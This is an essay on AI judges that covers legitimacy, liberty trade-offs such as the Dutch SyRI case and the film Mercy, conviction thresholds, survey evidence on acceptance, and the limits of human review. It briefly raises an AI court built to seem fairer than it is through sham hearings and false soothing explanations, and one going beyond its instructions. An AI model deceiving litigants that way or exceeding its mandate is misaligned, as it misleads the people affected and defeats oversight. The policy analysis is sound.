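Some opponents would reject an AI judge even if it could explain itself perfectly. Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, objects to the idea behind the 2026 film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge gives a defendant a guilt score of 97.5% and he must get it down to 92% to stay alive. A program can measure how much uncertainty there is, but Chakravarti thinks jurors must also ask what kind of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means the prosecution has failed to prove its case.

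Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces "reasonable doubt" to medieval Christians who feared that judging and punishing belonged to God. Whitman suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict comforted jurors by letting twelve people share the moral responsibility. She thinks this unease is part of what makes a conviction legitimate. Jurors ought to feel the gravity of possibly hurting an innocent person, and by convicting they show that they are willing to answer for the punishment.

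Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes a similar argument about judges. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks that judging depends partly on moral and emotional responses, and that AI cannot empathise with people and "their failings and their follies". He also predicts that people will be less willing to accept defeat when a machine decides the case. Experiments can test this claim about perceived legitimacy.

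The best reply to both of them starts with the interests of an innocent defendant. Suppose an anguished jury convicts 5% of the innocent people it tries, and a program that feels nothing convicts 1%. An innocent person would have good reason to choose the program, because the jurors' distress doesn't help her once she is in prison. Emotions can also cause mistakes, since jurors may empathise most easily with people who resemble them. If doubt is valuable because it makes people careful, a program might be designed to be careful too, for instance by not convicting when a small change in the evidence would alter its verdict.

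This reply succeeds against the claim that human feeling leads to better verdicts, because evidence could refute that claim. It does less to answer the point about responsibility. Convicting someone means blaming her on behalf of the community, as well as predicting that she committed a crime. Blame normally comes from someone who can be wrong about her, regret it, and have to face her afterwards. An AI system can produce an apology, but it has nothing at stake in the mistake.

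Supporters could say that the officials who approved the system would take responsibility for its verdicts. That may be enough for a parking fine, but it falls short for a prison sentence, because the officials evaluated the system and never considered whether the defendant should go to prison. If she turns out to be innocent, they can truthfully say they knew nothing about her case.

The argument from responsibility is therefore strong for serious punishment and weak for routine debts, where nobody expects the decision to trouble a judge. It is also an argument against some human judging. In Vos's example, a judge has 1,000 machine recommendations to approve. If the judge had no time to read the files, they would sign each sentence without any person having doubted whether the defendant deserved it.

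## May a society give up civil liberties for safety or speed?

A government could agree that litigants deserve reasons, and a judge who can answer for them, and still give these up because careful hearings take time, during which people suffer from crime and delay. In the film *Mercy*, Los Angeles has made this choice by 2029, after a surge in crime. AI judges with access to every device in the city try people accused of violent offences. Each trial lasts 90 minutes, and a defendant who can't bring his guilt score down to 92% in that time is executed in his chair.

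The court in the film makes three trades. It cuts procedure to save time, gives up privacy to get more accurate verdicts, and accepts that it will kill some innocent people to reduce crime. Each trade needs its own argument, because someone could sensibly accept one and refuse the others.

### The case for each trade

The usual argument for all three is that a society should add up the gains and losses of everyone affected and choose the option with the best total.

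A faster court could help more people even if it made more mistakes. Suppose 10,000 tenants a year have good claims against their landlords, but a full hearing takes two years to arrive and half of them give up. If the court rules correctly for 95% of the rest, 4,750 tenants get what they are owed and 250 are wrongly refused. If an AI system ruled on written submissions within a week, with 90% accuracy, nobody would give up, so 9,000 tenants would get what they are owed and 1,000 would be wrongly refused. These numbers are invented, but a long enough backlog could produce similar ones.

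Surveillance can make verdicts more accurate, which benefits innocent people too. A court that can see phone locations and camera footage will usually make fewer mistakes than one that relies on witnesses' memories. In *Mercy*, the accused detective, Chris Raven, uses other people's cameras and accounts to show that he didn't murder his wife. On the aggregative view, a small loss of privacy for millions of people may be justified if it keeps a few of those people out of prison or saves their lives.

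The argument for risking more wrongful convictions has the same form, though it is more uncomfortable. Suppose a country demands slightly less proof and so convicts 100 more innocent people a year, along with 1,000 more guilty ones who would otherwise have killed 150 people. Someone who cares about innocent victims seems to have a reason to approve. One problem is that when a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime, the police stop looking for the person who committed it, so some of the extra convictions would protect nobody.

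### Rawls and Dworkin

The American philosopher John Rawls rejected this way of adding up gains and losses. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that it treats a society like one person, who may sensibly accept pain today for a larger gain tomorrow. But when a court jails an innocent woman to deter crime, she suffers for other people's benefit. Rawls therefore gave the basic liberties priority over other social goals. A society may restrict them only for the sake of liberty, not for wealth or convenience, and any inequality in liberty must be acceptable to those who have less.

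Rawls could allow shorter court procedures if they gave everyone better access to the law, but not merely because they saved the treasury money. A tenant who would otherwise never get a hearing, for example, gains legal protection from a quick one.

Surveillance is a harder case because privacy is not on Rawls's list of basic liberties. But freedom of speech is on the list, and surveillance seems to reduce it. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,003 American adults, 25% said they had ever held back a post or message because they worried the government might be monitoring it. People may misremember their motives, but even half that percentage would be a substantial loss of speech.

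Rawls's theory offers its weakest objection, perhaps surprisingly, to wrongful convictions. Safety from assault is part of the liberty of the person, so a supporter of tougher courts can claim to be trading liberty for liberty. Everyone might accept that trade if they all ran the same risk of wrongful conviction and gained the same protection from crime. The supporter's argument fails if one group runs most of the risk.

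The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps", meaning that a gain in general welfare that would normally justify a policy is not enough if the policy violates a right. If a right gave way whenever violating it would increase general welfare, it would make no difference to which policies were justified.

A court can be sure of never convicting an innocent person only if it never convicts anyone. Dworkin argued in *Principle, Policy, Procedure* that innocent people have a right not to be convicted, but no right to the most accurate trial that money can buy. He thought they do have a right to trial rules that treat a wrongful conviction as a special moral harm, beyond the years in prison, and that give this harm the same weight for everyone. A state may therefore decide that a further forensic test is too expensive, but it must not give less weight to wrongful convictions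 in poor districts because crime is higher there.

### Don't rights already yield in emergencies?

A supporter of these trades could reply that no government treats rights as trumps. In 2020 governments confined millions of healthy people to their homes. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend many rights, including parts of the right to a fair trial, during a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Dworkin himself accepted that a state may override a right to prevent a catastrophe, and Rawls gave liberty priority only in reasonably favourable conditions.

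The reply shows that rights are not absolute, but not that a state may suspend them for ordinary gains. Under Article 15 a state may go only as far as the emergency strictly requires, and it may never suspend certain rights, such as the right not to be tortured. The suspension must also end when the emergency does. If a government adopted an AI court to clear a backlog, there would be no such end, because the court would be just as cheap after the backlog was gone. The comparison with emergencies might justify a temporary AI court in a region where an earthquake had destroyed the courthouses, but it gives little support for a permanent one.

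### The proportionality test

Most limits on rights have nothing to do with emergencies. A city that puts cameras in its stations limits privacy on an ordinary Tuesday. Many courts judge such limits by a proportionality test, which usually has four steps:

1. Legitimate aim. The state must be pursuing a goal that can justify limiting the right, such as preventing crime.
2. Suitability. The measure must be capable of advancing that goal.
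3. Necessity. No milder measure would achieve the goal as well.
4. Balance. The benefit must be worth the harm to the people whose right the state is limiting.

A measure that fails any step of the test is unlawful. This is stricter than weighing total benefits against total harms, because a state can't justify an intrusive measure by its net benefit if a less intrusive one would have worked.

A Dutch case from 2020 shows how the test applies to a government algorithm. The Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, looked for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Several agencies formed a group and asked the social affairs minister to run the system, typically on one neighbourhood. A data bureau replaced names with codes and linked the agencies' files, which could cover up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and benefits. A risk model gave points for each warning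 sign, with more for rarer signs. If the total passed a cut-off, analysts at a government inspectorate decoded the file, removed apparent mistakes and decided whether to issue a "risk report". The report meant only that a person deserved investigation, but it could stay on file for two years, and no law required anyone to tell the person about it.

A coalition of civil society groups and two writers sued the state. The Hague District Court (2020) used the terms of Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, but its reasoning fits the four steps.

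Nobody disputed the aim of fighting fraud, and the coalition did not contest the state's fraud figures, which included €153 million in social security and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare. The coalition argued that SyRI had caught hardly anyone, but the judges didn't require the state to prove in advance that the system worked, and they found it not unsuitable. The coalition also proposed stricter checks when people first apply for benefits as a milder measure, but the judges thought it had offered too few facts to show that these would make SyRI unnecessary.

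SyRI failed the balancing test. The state kept the risk model secret because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the judges couldn't check its claim that SyRI was only a simple decision tree. They also couldn't tell whether SyRI treated a low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, a serious concern because the state had used it only in what it called problem districts. No independent body reviewed projects before they began. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 and did not bind the organisations that had won the case or the people they represented.

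The state's defeat was limited. The Hague District Court did not object to risk profiles as such, left the agencies' power to share data in place, and refused to order the state to publish its model. A more open system with independent review might have passed. The ruling therefore leaves room for trading some privacy for better fraud detection, provided that someone outside the government can see what privacy is lost and what is gained in return.

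The judges were too generous about suitability, though. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls it somewhat disappointing that they accepted the state's claim of a "pressing social need", while noting that the Convention gives states some latitude. If nobody knows how much fraud a system finds, a court is weighing a real loss of privacy against a benefit the state only hopes for. A government that wants AI in its courts could run a pilot first and publish the results, so that judges could rely less on its claims about the benefit.

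### How sure should a court be before it convicts?

Judges have no common unit for weighing privacy against fraud, but a simple formula exists for wrongful convictions. A court with a guilt score could apply it directly.

Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty. Count the harm of acquitting a guilty person as 1 and the harm of convicting an innocent person as *k*, and count a correct verdict as no harm at all. Then:

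expected harm of convicting = (1 − *p*) × *k*

expected harm of acquitting = *p* × 1

Convicting does less expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *k* is smaller than *p*. Rearranging gives:

convict if *p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taking this as *k* = 10 gives a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.909. Conversely, a threshold *t* corresponds to *k* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). The 92% threshold in *Mercy* gives 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 11.5, which implies that whoever designed that court thought killing an innocent person was 11.5 times as bad as letting a guilty one go.

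| Harm of convicting an innocent person (*k*) | Threshold for conviction | Innocent people per 1,000 convictions, if every score is exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 91 |
| 11.5 | 0.920 | 80 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 10 |

In practice most scores would be above the threshold. Suppose the convicted defendants have an average score of 0.95 and the scores are calibrated, meaning that 95% of the people who score 0.95 are guilty. Out of 1,000 convictions, 50 would be of innocent people.

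The system would be working exactly as its designers intended when it produced these 50 convictions. With *k* at 10, convicting all 1,000 people does 50 × 10 = 500 units of harm, while acquitting them all does 950.

Human courts convict innocent people too, and nobody knows how many. Jurors never have to say how sure they are, and two juries may require different levels of certainty to convict. A published threshold would at least let the public see and debate the tradeoff between convicting innocent people and acquitting guilty ones.

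### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't determine who should choose *k*. Lowering a threshold from 0.92 to 0.90 reduces *k* from 11.5 to 9, and more innocent people will go to prison, even though the change looks like a technical adjustment. A legislature should make that choice in public, and a software supplier should not be able to make it in an update. The right value may also depend on the sentence, because the state can release and compensate a prisoner later found innocent, but not someone it has executed.

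The total also doesn't show who suffers from the mistakes. If the police search one district twice as often as another, coincidences will implicate its innocent residents twice as often, even if every score is accurate. People in safer districts may get much of the benefit and little of the risk. SyRI's critics similarly argued that inspectors who look for fraud only in poor neighbourhoods will find it there, and that the neighbourhoods' reputations will get worse.

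A score can also be calibrated for the whole population and badly wrong for part of it. Suppose all 1,000 convicted defendants scored 0.95. Of these, 800 belong to a majority group, and 20 of them are innocent. The other 200 belong to a minority, and 30 of them are innocent. The total is still 50, so the score passes an overall test. But 15% of the convicted minority defendants are innocent, compared with 2.5% of the majority. Their real probability of guilt is 0.85, which is below the threshold of 0.909, so the formula would have acquitted all 200 if the court had known. Testers can find this only if they check each group separately.

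The formula also uses only the probability of guilt, regardless of the kind of evidence behind it. Philosophers of law use the example of a prison yard where a video shows 95 of 100 prisoners attacking a guard, but is too blurred to make out any faces. Each prisoner has a 0.95 chance of being guilty, so under the formula a court should convict all 100, although it knows that five are innocent and has no evidence that singles anyone out. Most people find this unacceptable. Eric Loomis similarly complained that his risk score in Wisconsin described a group instead of him.

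### Which protections does "Mercy" remove?

Raven's trial shows what can disappear when a court makes all three trades at once:

- The presumption of innocence. Raven begins at 97.5% and has to bring the score down. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof in the same way, but over money.
- The right to silence. If he says nothing for 90 minutes, he dies.
- Time and help to prepare a defence. He has to be his own lawyer and detective, strapped to a chair, on the day he learns that his wife is dead.
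- A judge separate from the investigation. The AI judge searches the records, calculates the score and presides over the trial.
- A jury. No group of citizens has to agree that he is guilty.
- Privacy, including other people's. The court can open the messages and camera footage of relatives and neighbours whom nobody suspects of anything.
- An appeal. The execution follows as soon as the time runs out.

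The film's court also forbids AI to take a human life, but it gets around the rule with a timer that the AI doesn't control. The AI can only release a defendant whose score has fallen far enough. The sentence is a default ruling that no human reviews. A ban on killing by machines does little to protect a defendant unless it also requires a person to decide that he should die.

The court does free Raven, who is innocent, after giving him more investigative power than most real defendants will ever have. But the first man it executed for murder, David Webb, was innocent too. A police officer had thrown away the phone that supported his alibi because she wanted the first AI verdict to show that the system worked. The AI judge finds footage of her doing it when the court reopens the case. An appeal would have been slower, but it might have saved him. *Mercy* is fiction and can't show how often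 this would happen. It illustrates why a better model can't replace a second hearing, since any score depends on the evidence the police provide and on what someone thinks to look for.

### How readily do people make these trades?

Many people say they would give up liberties when they are frightened. For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues collected about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, an average of 77% were willing to sacrifice their own rights to protect the health of society, from 42% in Japan to 83% in China. These figures include people who were only slightly willing, because the researchers counted any answer of 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10.

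Fear seems to cause some of this willingness. Alsan and colleagues showed a randomly chosen half of one sample how quickly the virus could overwhelm hospitals. They estimate from this that a one-standard-deviation rise in worry about health made people 16 percentage points more willing to sacrifice their rights, though the margin of error is wide. The same rise increased support for letting experts govern instead of the government by about three-quarters of a point on a four-point scale. Some of the willingness faded as people became less worried in the spring of 2020. A government that wanted permanent AI courts would therefore have the best chance of getting public consent during a panic, when that consent would be the weakest justification for them.

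Americans are more divided about crime and terrorism. In 2023, about half thought it was sometimes necessary to give up rights to fight terrorism and half did not, according to AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed to fight terrorism* (2023). When YouGov asked in June 2026 whether people would sacrifice more privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism, 34% said they would, 38% said they wouldn't and 28% weren't sure. The question took the benefit as given, but no real government can guarantee it. Americans also seem wary of AI surveillance. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) reports that 54% consider AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, and 70% agree that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution.

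These polls ask about "rights" or "privacy" in general, but the answers change when a question specifies whose rights or privacy is at stake. In the YouGov survey, 24% found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of US citizens, 36% that of Muslims, and 56% that of illegal immigrants. Many Muslims in America are US citizens, so some respondents must have been willing to give up their Muslim fellow citizens' protection from monitoring, even though they wanted that protection for citizens in general.

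People can give up only their own claims, so respondents' willingness to restrict other people's rights can't count as those people's consent, any more than a majority's vote for an AI court counts as the consent of the people it outvoted. That willingness is not always selfish, though. In the more detailed of the two surveys by Alsan and colleagues, 72.4% of respondents would give up their own rights and 70.5% would restrict other people's, so most may have wanted the same rules for everyone.

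Willingness to give up rights also varied by income and race in that survey. People in the poorest quarter were 14 percentage points less willing than people in the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. Alsan and colleagues link the racial gap to Black Americans' long struggle for those rights. Governments used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods and Robodebt against people on benefits. If they keep using such systems in this way, the people most likely to lose rights will be among those least willing to give them up.

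## Do people accept rulings made by AI?

A person who supports AI courts in a survey may feel differently after one rules against her. This matters because courts rely on most losing parties to obey rulings without being forced to.

The American psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews the research behind this idea, known as procedural justice. Litigants who think the procedure was fair are more likely to recognise a court's authority and accept its decision. Litigants want to tell their side, often even when it has little effect on the result, because a hearing shows that the court takes them seriously. They also want reasons for the decision, and losers ask for them more often than winners do.

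Perceived legitimacy therefore affects what a court costs to run. Suppose an AI court saves £100 on each of 10,000 rulings, or £1 million in total. If 1,000 more losing parties refuse to pay because they feel cheated, pursuing them at £1,000 each would use up the entire saving. These figures are invented, and the main experiments on AI judges don't provide real ones because they measure people's opinions rather than whether people obey rulings.

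### The fairness gap

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with Americans. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one of three stories in which a man called John Smith loses:

- An arbitration ends with John getting no refund for a $2,500 camera that he thinks arrived with a smudged lens.
- Police find four pounds of marijuana in John's car, and he is refused bail.
- John robs a bank, a teller dies of a heart attack, and he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter, 15 years.

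The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was "interpretable", meaning anyone could work out how much each factor counted. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. When the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in March 2021, the gap was 0.58 points. Both times, a hearing and an interpretable decision each raised ratings by about 0.3 points.

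Chen and colleagues describe these two features as ways to reduce the gap. But the features helped human judges at least as much as the algorithm, as the averages implied by their regression results for the bail experiment show:

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Hearing | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Not interpretable | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Interpretable | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

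The small differences between the gaps could be due to chance. An algorithm can make up for the gap by offering a hearing and an interpretable decision when a human judge offers neither. Participants rated the two about equally fair, a result that Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting".

This could matter for minor criminal charges in England and Wales, many of which a magistrate decides from written documents alone. An AI system that listened to the defendant might seem just as fair as that magistrate. But where judges already hold hearings and explain their rulings, an AI that did the same would probably still seem less fair.

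The researchers also estimated how much different beliefs about the algorithm contributed to the gap in the bail experiment. The belief that it was less accurate accounted for about 29% of the gap, and the belief that it considered the facts less thoroughly accounted for 27%. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and only 2% came from doubts about whether he had been able to put his case. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap might shrink or even reverse if machines prove more accurate than judges.

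That may be too hopeful. The percentages depend on the assumption that nothing else influenced both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which nobody can check. For example, someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might rate it lower on everything. Participants also thought the algorithm was less accurate than the human judges, even though the researchers had described both as predicting risk "to a very high degree of accuracy". People might likewise disbelieve excellent test results published by a real AI court.

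### Do reasons close the gap?

Reasons did more for machines in a German experiment. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people official decisions on three requests: an asylum seeker's wish to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application for a master's degree. Some participants saw a letter with an official's signature, and others saw a notice that the decision was fully automated. The researchers also varied the reasons. In the daycare case, the mother learned that she had no place and got one of the following:

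- no reasons
- a sentence saying that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations"
- the general rule, which was that places depend on the capacity of the centres a parent selects
- the rule and the cause, which was that her chosen centres were full
- the rule and what would have changed the result, which was that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

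When people got no reasons, or reasons that ignored the individual case, they rated automated decisions at least 0.47 points lower than human ones on a seven-point scale. The gap fell to 0.17 points when the letter gave the cause of the decision, and to 0.21 when it explained what would have changed the result. Giving the cause raised ratings by about 1.2 points for automated decisions and 0.8 for human ones, compared with giving no reasons.

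Individual reasons narrowed the gap in the German study, whereas interpretability did not in the American bail experiment. One likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues told participants that John could find out how the decision was made but never showed them the explanation, while the German participants read an actual reason. People may assume that an official has looked at the case even if she doesn't say so, but want proof that a machine has. This is a guess, since the two studies also differed in country and in the kind of decision.

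The type of decision mattered in Germany too. When decisions came with individual reasons, the gap almost vanished for university admission (0.06 to 0.08 points) but remained for daycare (0.26 to 0.36 points). All three decisions in the study were administrative ones that people don't normally expect a judge to make, so the study is only indirect evidence about courts.

The participants also couldn't tell whether the reasons they were given were the real ones, and false reasons would presumably have satisfied them just as well. Even the sentence about "applicable regulations", which explains nothing, raised ratings by about 0.4 points for officials and about 0.3 for machines. High fairness ratings therefore can't replace independent checks of the reasons.

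### Does it depend on the case?

People would presumably accept a machine's ruling on a refund more readily than one on a prison sentence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found more scepticism where people see AI as replacing judgement or threatening civil liberties.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between their three stories, but the estimated gap grew with the stakes, from 0.35 points for the refund to 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a constant gap from one that doubles, so the experiment is weak evidence that people are as open to AI sentencing as to AI refunds.

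In the same data, participants gave the algorithm that sentenced John to 15 years an average fairness rating of about 4.4, but gave the human arbitrator in the camera dispute only 3.6. Participants may distrust private arbitration, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or they may have felt sorrier for a disappointed customer than for a bank robber. Either way, who made the decision was not the main influence on how fair it seemed.

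People seem much more accepting of AI when it only assists a judge. In a survey of 2,246 Kenyans, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey*, Brian Flanagan and colleagues described four cases in which a court relied on legal research. In one, a man rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, and the court has to decide whether he broke a rule against riding there. Overall, participants found the rulings just as legitimate when the research came from "a special computer program" as when it came from a person. They showed a small bias against the program in only one case, which was about sleeping in a station. The result supports the lower rungs of the ladder of delegation, but we can't infer from it whether Kenyans would accept an AI judge, and some participants may have pictured the program as little more than a search engine.

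In June 2025, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues asked 488 Germans about a court case between a tenant and a landlord in which an AI tool handles the dispute without a human judge (*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, 2026). Participants were mildly positive, on average rating their agreement that the benefits of this use outweigh its risks at 3.28 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.29 for AI legal advice. They named saving time as the main benefit and errors as the main risk, followed by the lack of a human element.

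This is modest support for AI in tenancy disputes. The survey didn't compare the AI with a human judge, and it described the AI's task as "mediation", so some participants may have imagined the AI proposing a settlement that the parties could refuse. Kieslich and colleagues also cite an earlier German survey on 71 uses of AI, in which people saw using AI to decide legal cases as very risky and of limited benefit to society.

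In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) surveyed 793 students in Switzerland about AI in criminal courts. Both consistency and empathy affected whether they thought it permissible for AI to judge. This is in some tension with the American bail experiment, in which doubts about the algorithm's understanding explained little of the gap. The results may differ because empathy matters more to people when they consider whether AI should judge at all than when they rate one procedure, though students are also an unusual group.

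### Who is more willing to accept it?

The Swiss students who cared most about contact and solidarity with other people were especially sceptical, because they minded AI's lack of empathy more. In the tenancy survey, people with a university-level education were slightly more favourable than those with the least education. Women in the study by Henning and Langenbach rated fairness 0.17 to 0.31 points lower than men did. But those ratings cover human and automated decisions together, so they don't show that women object more to machines.

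Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans and found no sign that the people human institutions have treated worst are keener on AI in court. Respondents who reported more discrimination in their daily lives were no more favourable than others, and neither were those who thought the German legal system unfair. Respondents who believed that AI itself is fair tended to view its use in court more favourably. The survey is weak evidence about, for example, Black Americans, whose experience of police and courts may give them different reasons to want or fear an AI judge.

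### Will people get used to AI judges?

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls, thinks people will accept rulings made by AI. In *AI in Arbitration*, a speech from June, Vos (2026) called it "inevitable" that AI will become the judicial decision-maker in some fields, because its decisions will be reliable and cheaper. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) reports that he predicted, in a lecture at the Supreme Court of New South Wales, that litigants will "come to have confidence in machine-made decisions" once these prove at least as reliable as human ones. He expects people to accept machines "on economic grounds" for small disputes, according to Legal Futures' *Vos*.

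In 2023 the Master of the Rolls expected people's acceptance of rulings by machines to depend on the kind of case. Legal Cheek's *‘Robo judges’ could make legal rulings, says Master of the Rolls* (2023) quotes him as saying that humans were unlikely ever to accept machines' decisions about the welfare of children, but that parties to commercial and compensation disputes might gain confidence in machines sooner than many expect.

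In *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*, Botsford (2026) reports that Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, asked students whether they would trust the legal process if AI decided a dispute over a child against them. He suspected they wouldn't, and he warned that using AI without proper checks could destroy trust. His deputy, Lord Sales, thinks people may come to accept automated rulings in low-value civil disputes, especially if the parties agree, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*.

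Existing research can't settle this disagreement because it mostly records how people react to short fictional cases. Participants who read about a defendant's bail don't risk jail themselves, and few have probably lost a real case to a machine. People who do lose one may be angrier than the ratings suggest, or relieved that it is over. The American experiments also took place before ChatGPT was released in 2022, when most people had never had a conversation with an AI system.

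Attitudes may well change with use. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh notes that people eventually accepted life insurance and in vitro fertilisation. He expects cheap, fast AI judging to overcome their unease too, because many see the current system as slow and biased towards the rich. The German tenancy survey provides little support for his prediction, since people who used generative AI more often were not significantly more favourable. But the survey measured attitudes only once, and using a chatbot is very different from losing a case to one. Experience could also make people more hostile. Australians lived with Robodebt for four years, and it ended in a class action.

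A proper test of Vos's prediction would have to follow people who lose their cases. A court could find claimants and defendants in small disputes who would accept either an AI or a human judge, and assign their cases to one or the other at random, with the same fee and wait. It could then compare how many losers in each group paid without enforcement, how many appealed, and how many thought the procedure fair. If, after several years of reliable AI decisions, people who lost before the AI were still less willing to accept the ruling than those who lost before a human, Vos would be wrong about confidence. People who volunteer for such an experiment are probably more open to AI than most, so the results would somewhat overstate how willing the public is to accept its rulings.

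A second group could choose between a ruling from a machine now and one from a judge in two years. If people picked the machine only when the wait for a judge was long, Vos would be right that they accept it on economic grounds. Their choice would be evidence that they dislike waiting, but not that they trust the machine.

English courts are unlikely to run this test soon. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, who will succeed Vos, has issued a new position statement under which AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case".

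### Can people accept an unjust court?

The court could be treating the losers in such a trial unjustly even if they paid up and called the procedure fair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design an AI to seem fairer than it is, with long hearings that don't affect the ruling and false but soothing explanations. A tenant might prefer an AI that let her talk for an hour but ignored what she said over one that read her papers carefully but asked her no questions.

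The public can also reject a court that is right. In the 1950s, many white Southerners refused to accept the US Supreme Court's rulings against segregated schools. Their anger made the rulings harder to enforce, but it did not weaken Black children's claim to equal schooling. Similarly, if most people distrusted an AI court because of a false rumour, their distrust would be a practical problem for the court but would not be evidence that it was unjust.

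Acceptance can make injustice harder to find. Someone who loses a case but is satisfied with the court's explanation has less reason to appeal, and appeals are one of the main ways courts discover their mistakes. If appeals fell after a court adopted AI, the rulings might have improved, or the system might just have become better at making losers feel heard. To find out which, the court would need independent judges to re-examine a random sample of unappealed cases.

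## Who would control an AI authority, and could its power be taken back?

People can correct an AI court's mistakes only if they have the time and skill to find them and the power to act. A judge might review each ruling, but the company that built the system and the ministry that bought it could also change how it rules. All of them could lose control if the country came to depend on the system, or if the system went beyond its instructions.

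### The reviewer

Most plans for AI in courts keep a person who can overrule the machine. Critics worry that this person will defer to it too readily, which is called automation bias. Experiments on officials have found less of this than critics might expect. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert before deciding, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm's. The civil servants took part shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful.

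The result fits Dyevre's finding that judges don't simply defer to risk scores. But we can't tell from it whether participants trusted both advisers too much. Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a study in which only about 10% of judges outperformed a program that predicts reoffending. A judge who often overrules the program is not necessarily a good safeguard.

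Language models create a different problem. In a study of a Shenzhen court that Nielsen and colleagues describe, judges decided the outcome first and then asked a language model to justify it. The judges weren't deferring to the model, but because its arguments always supported their initial view, they could easily overlook mistakes.

Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will turn to language models mostly in hard cases, where judges are least sure of themselves and the models may be most likely to fail. Seeing any answer, even a random one, can shift a person's judgment towards it. In one laboratory experiment, an arbitrary number influenced sentencing at least as much as precedent did. Nielsen and colleagues suggest software that shows several of a model's answers side by side, so that judges can see how much they vary, which they can't when an ordinary chatbot gives a single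 answer.

Better software won't help a judge who has no time to use it. Suppose she must approve 200 AI rulings in an eight-hour day, and 5% of them, or ten, are wrong. She has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can do 16 a day. If she picks them at random and never misses a mistake, she will find on average

16 × 0.05 = 0.8 wrong rulings a day

and approve the other 9.2. Checking all 200 properly would take 12 or 13 judges, which would use up much of the saving.

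A more accurate system would make it harder for her to stay alert. If 1% of the rulings were wrong, she would find a mistake about once every six working days, and most people would check less carefully after weeks of finding almost nothing.

Random checks are much better at measuring the system's error rate than at protecting the people whose cases it decides. In 220 working days, a reviewer would check 3,520 rulings, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The court would still not know which of the unchecked rulings to correct.

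In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can defend a doubtful program by pointing to the official who approves its output, and blame that official if something goes wrong. The Wisconsin court's reasoning in *Loomis* is open to this criticism, since the court allowed a secret risk score on the ground that a judge had made the decision.

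Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its form of human oversight works, before the public's representatives decide whether to approve it. This could delay some useful tools, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is especially important now that many laws require human oversight. His argument is a reason to stop treating a human reviewer's presence as proof that a person is in control, though not a reason to remove the reviewer.

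### One instruction, every case

A language model's rulings depend on its training and on the written instructions it receives with each case. Anyone who controls either can change the law as the court applies it. Suppose a ministry adds a sentence to an AI rent court's instructions, saying that a tenant who didn't report a fault in writing has accepted it. Tenants who complained only by phone would start losing cases the next day, even though Parliament had passed no new law.

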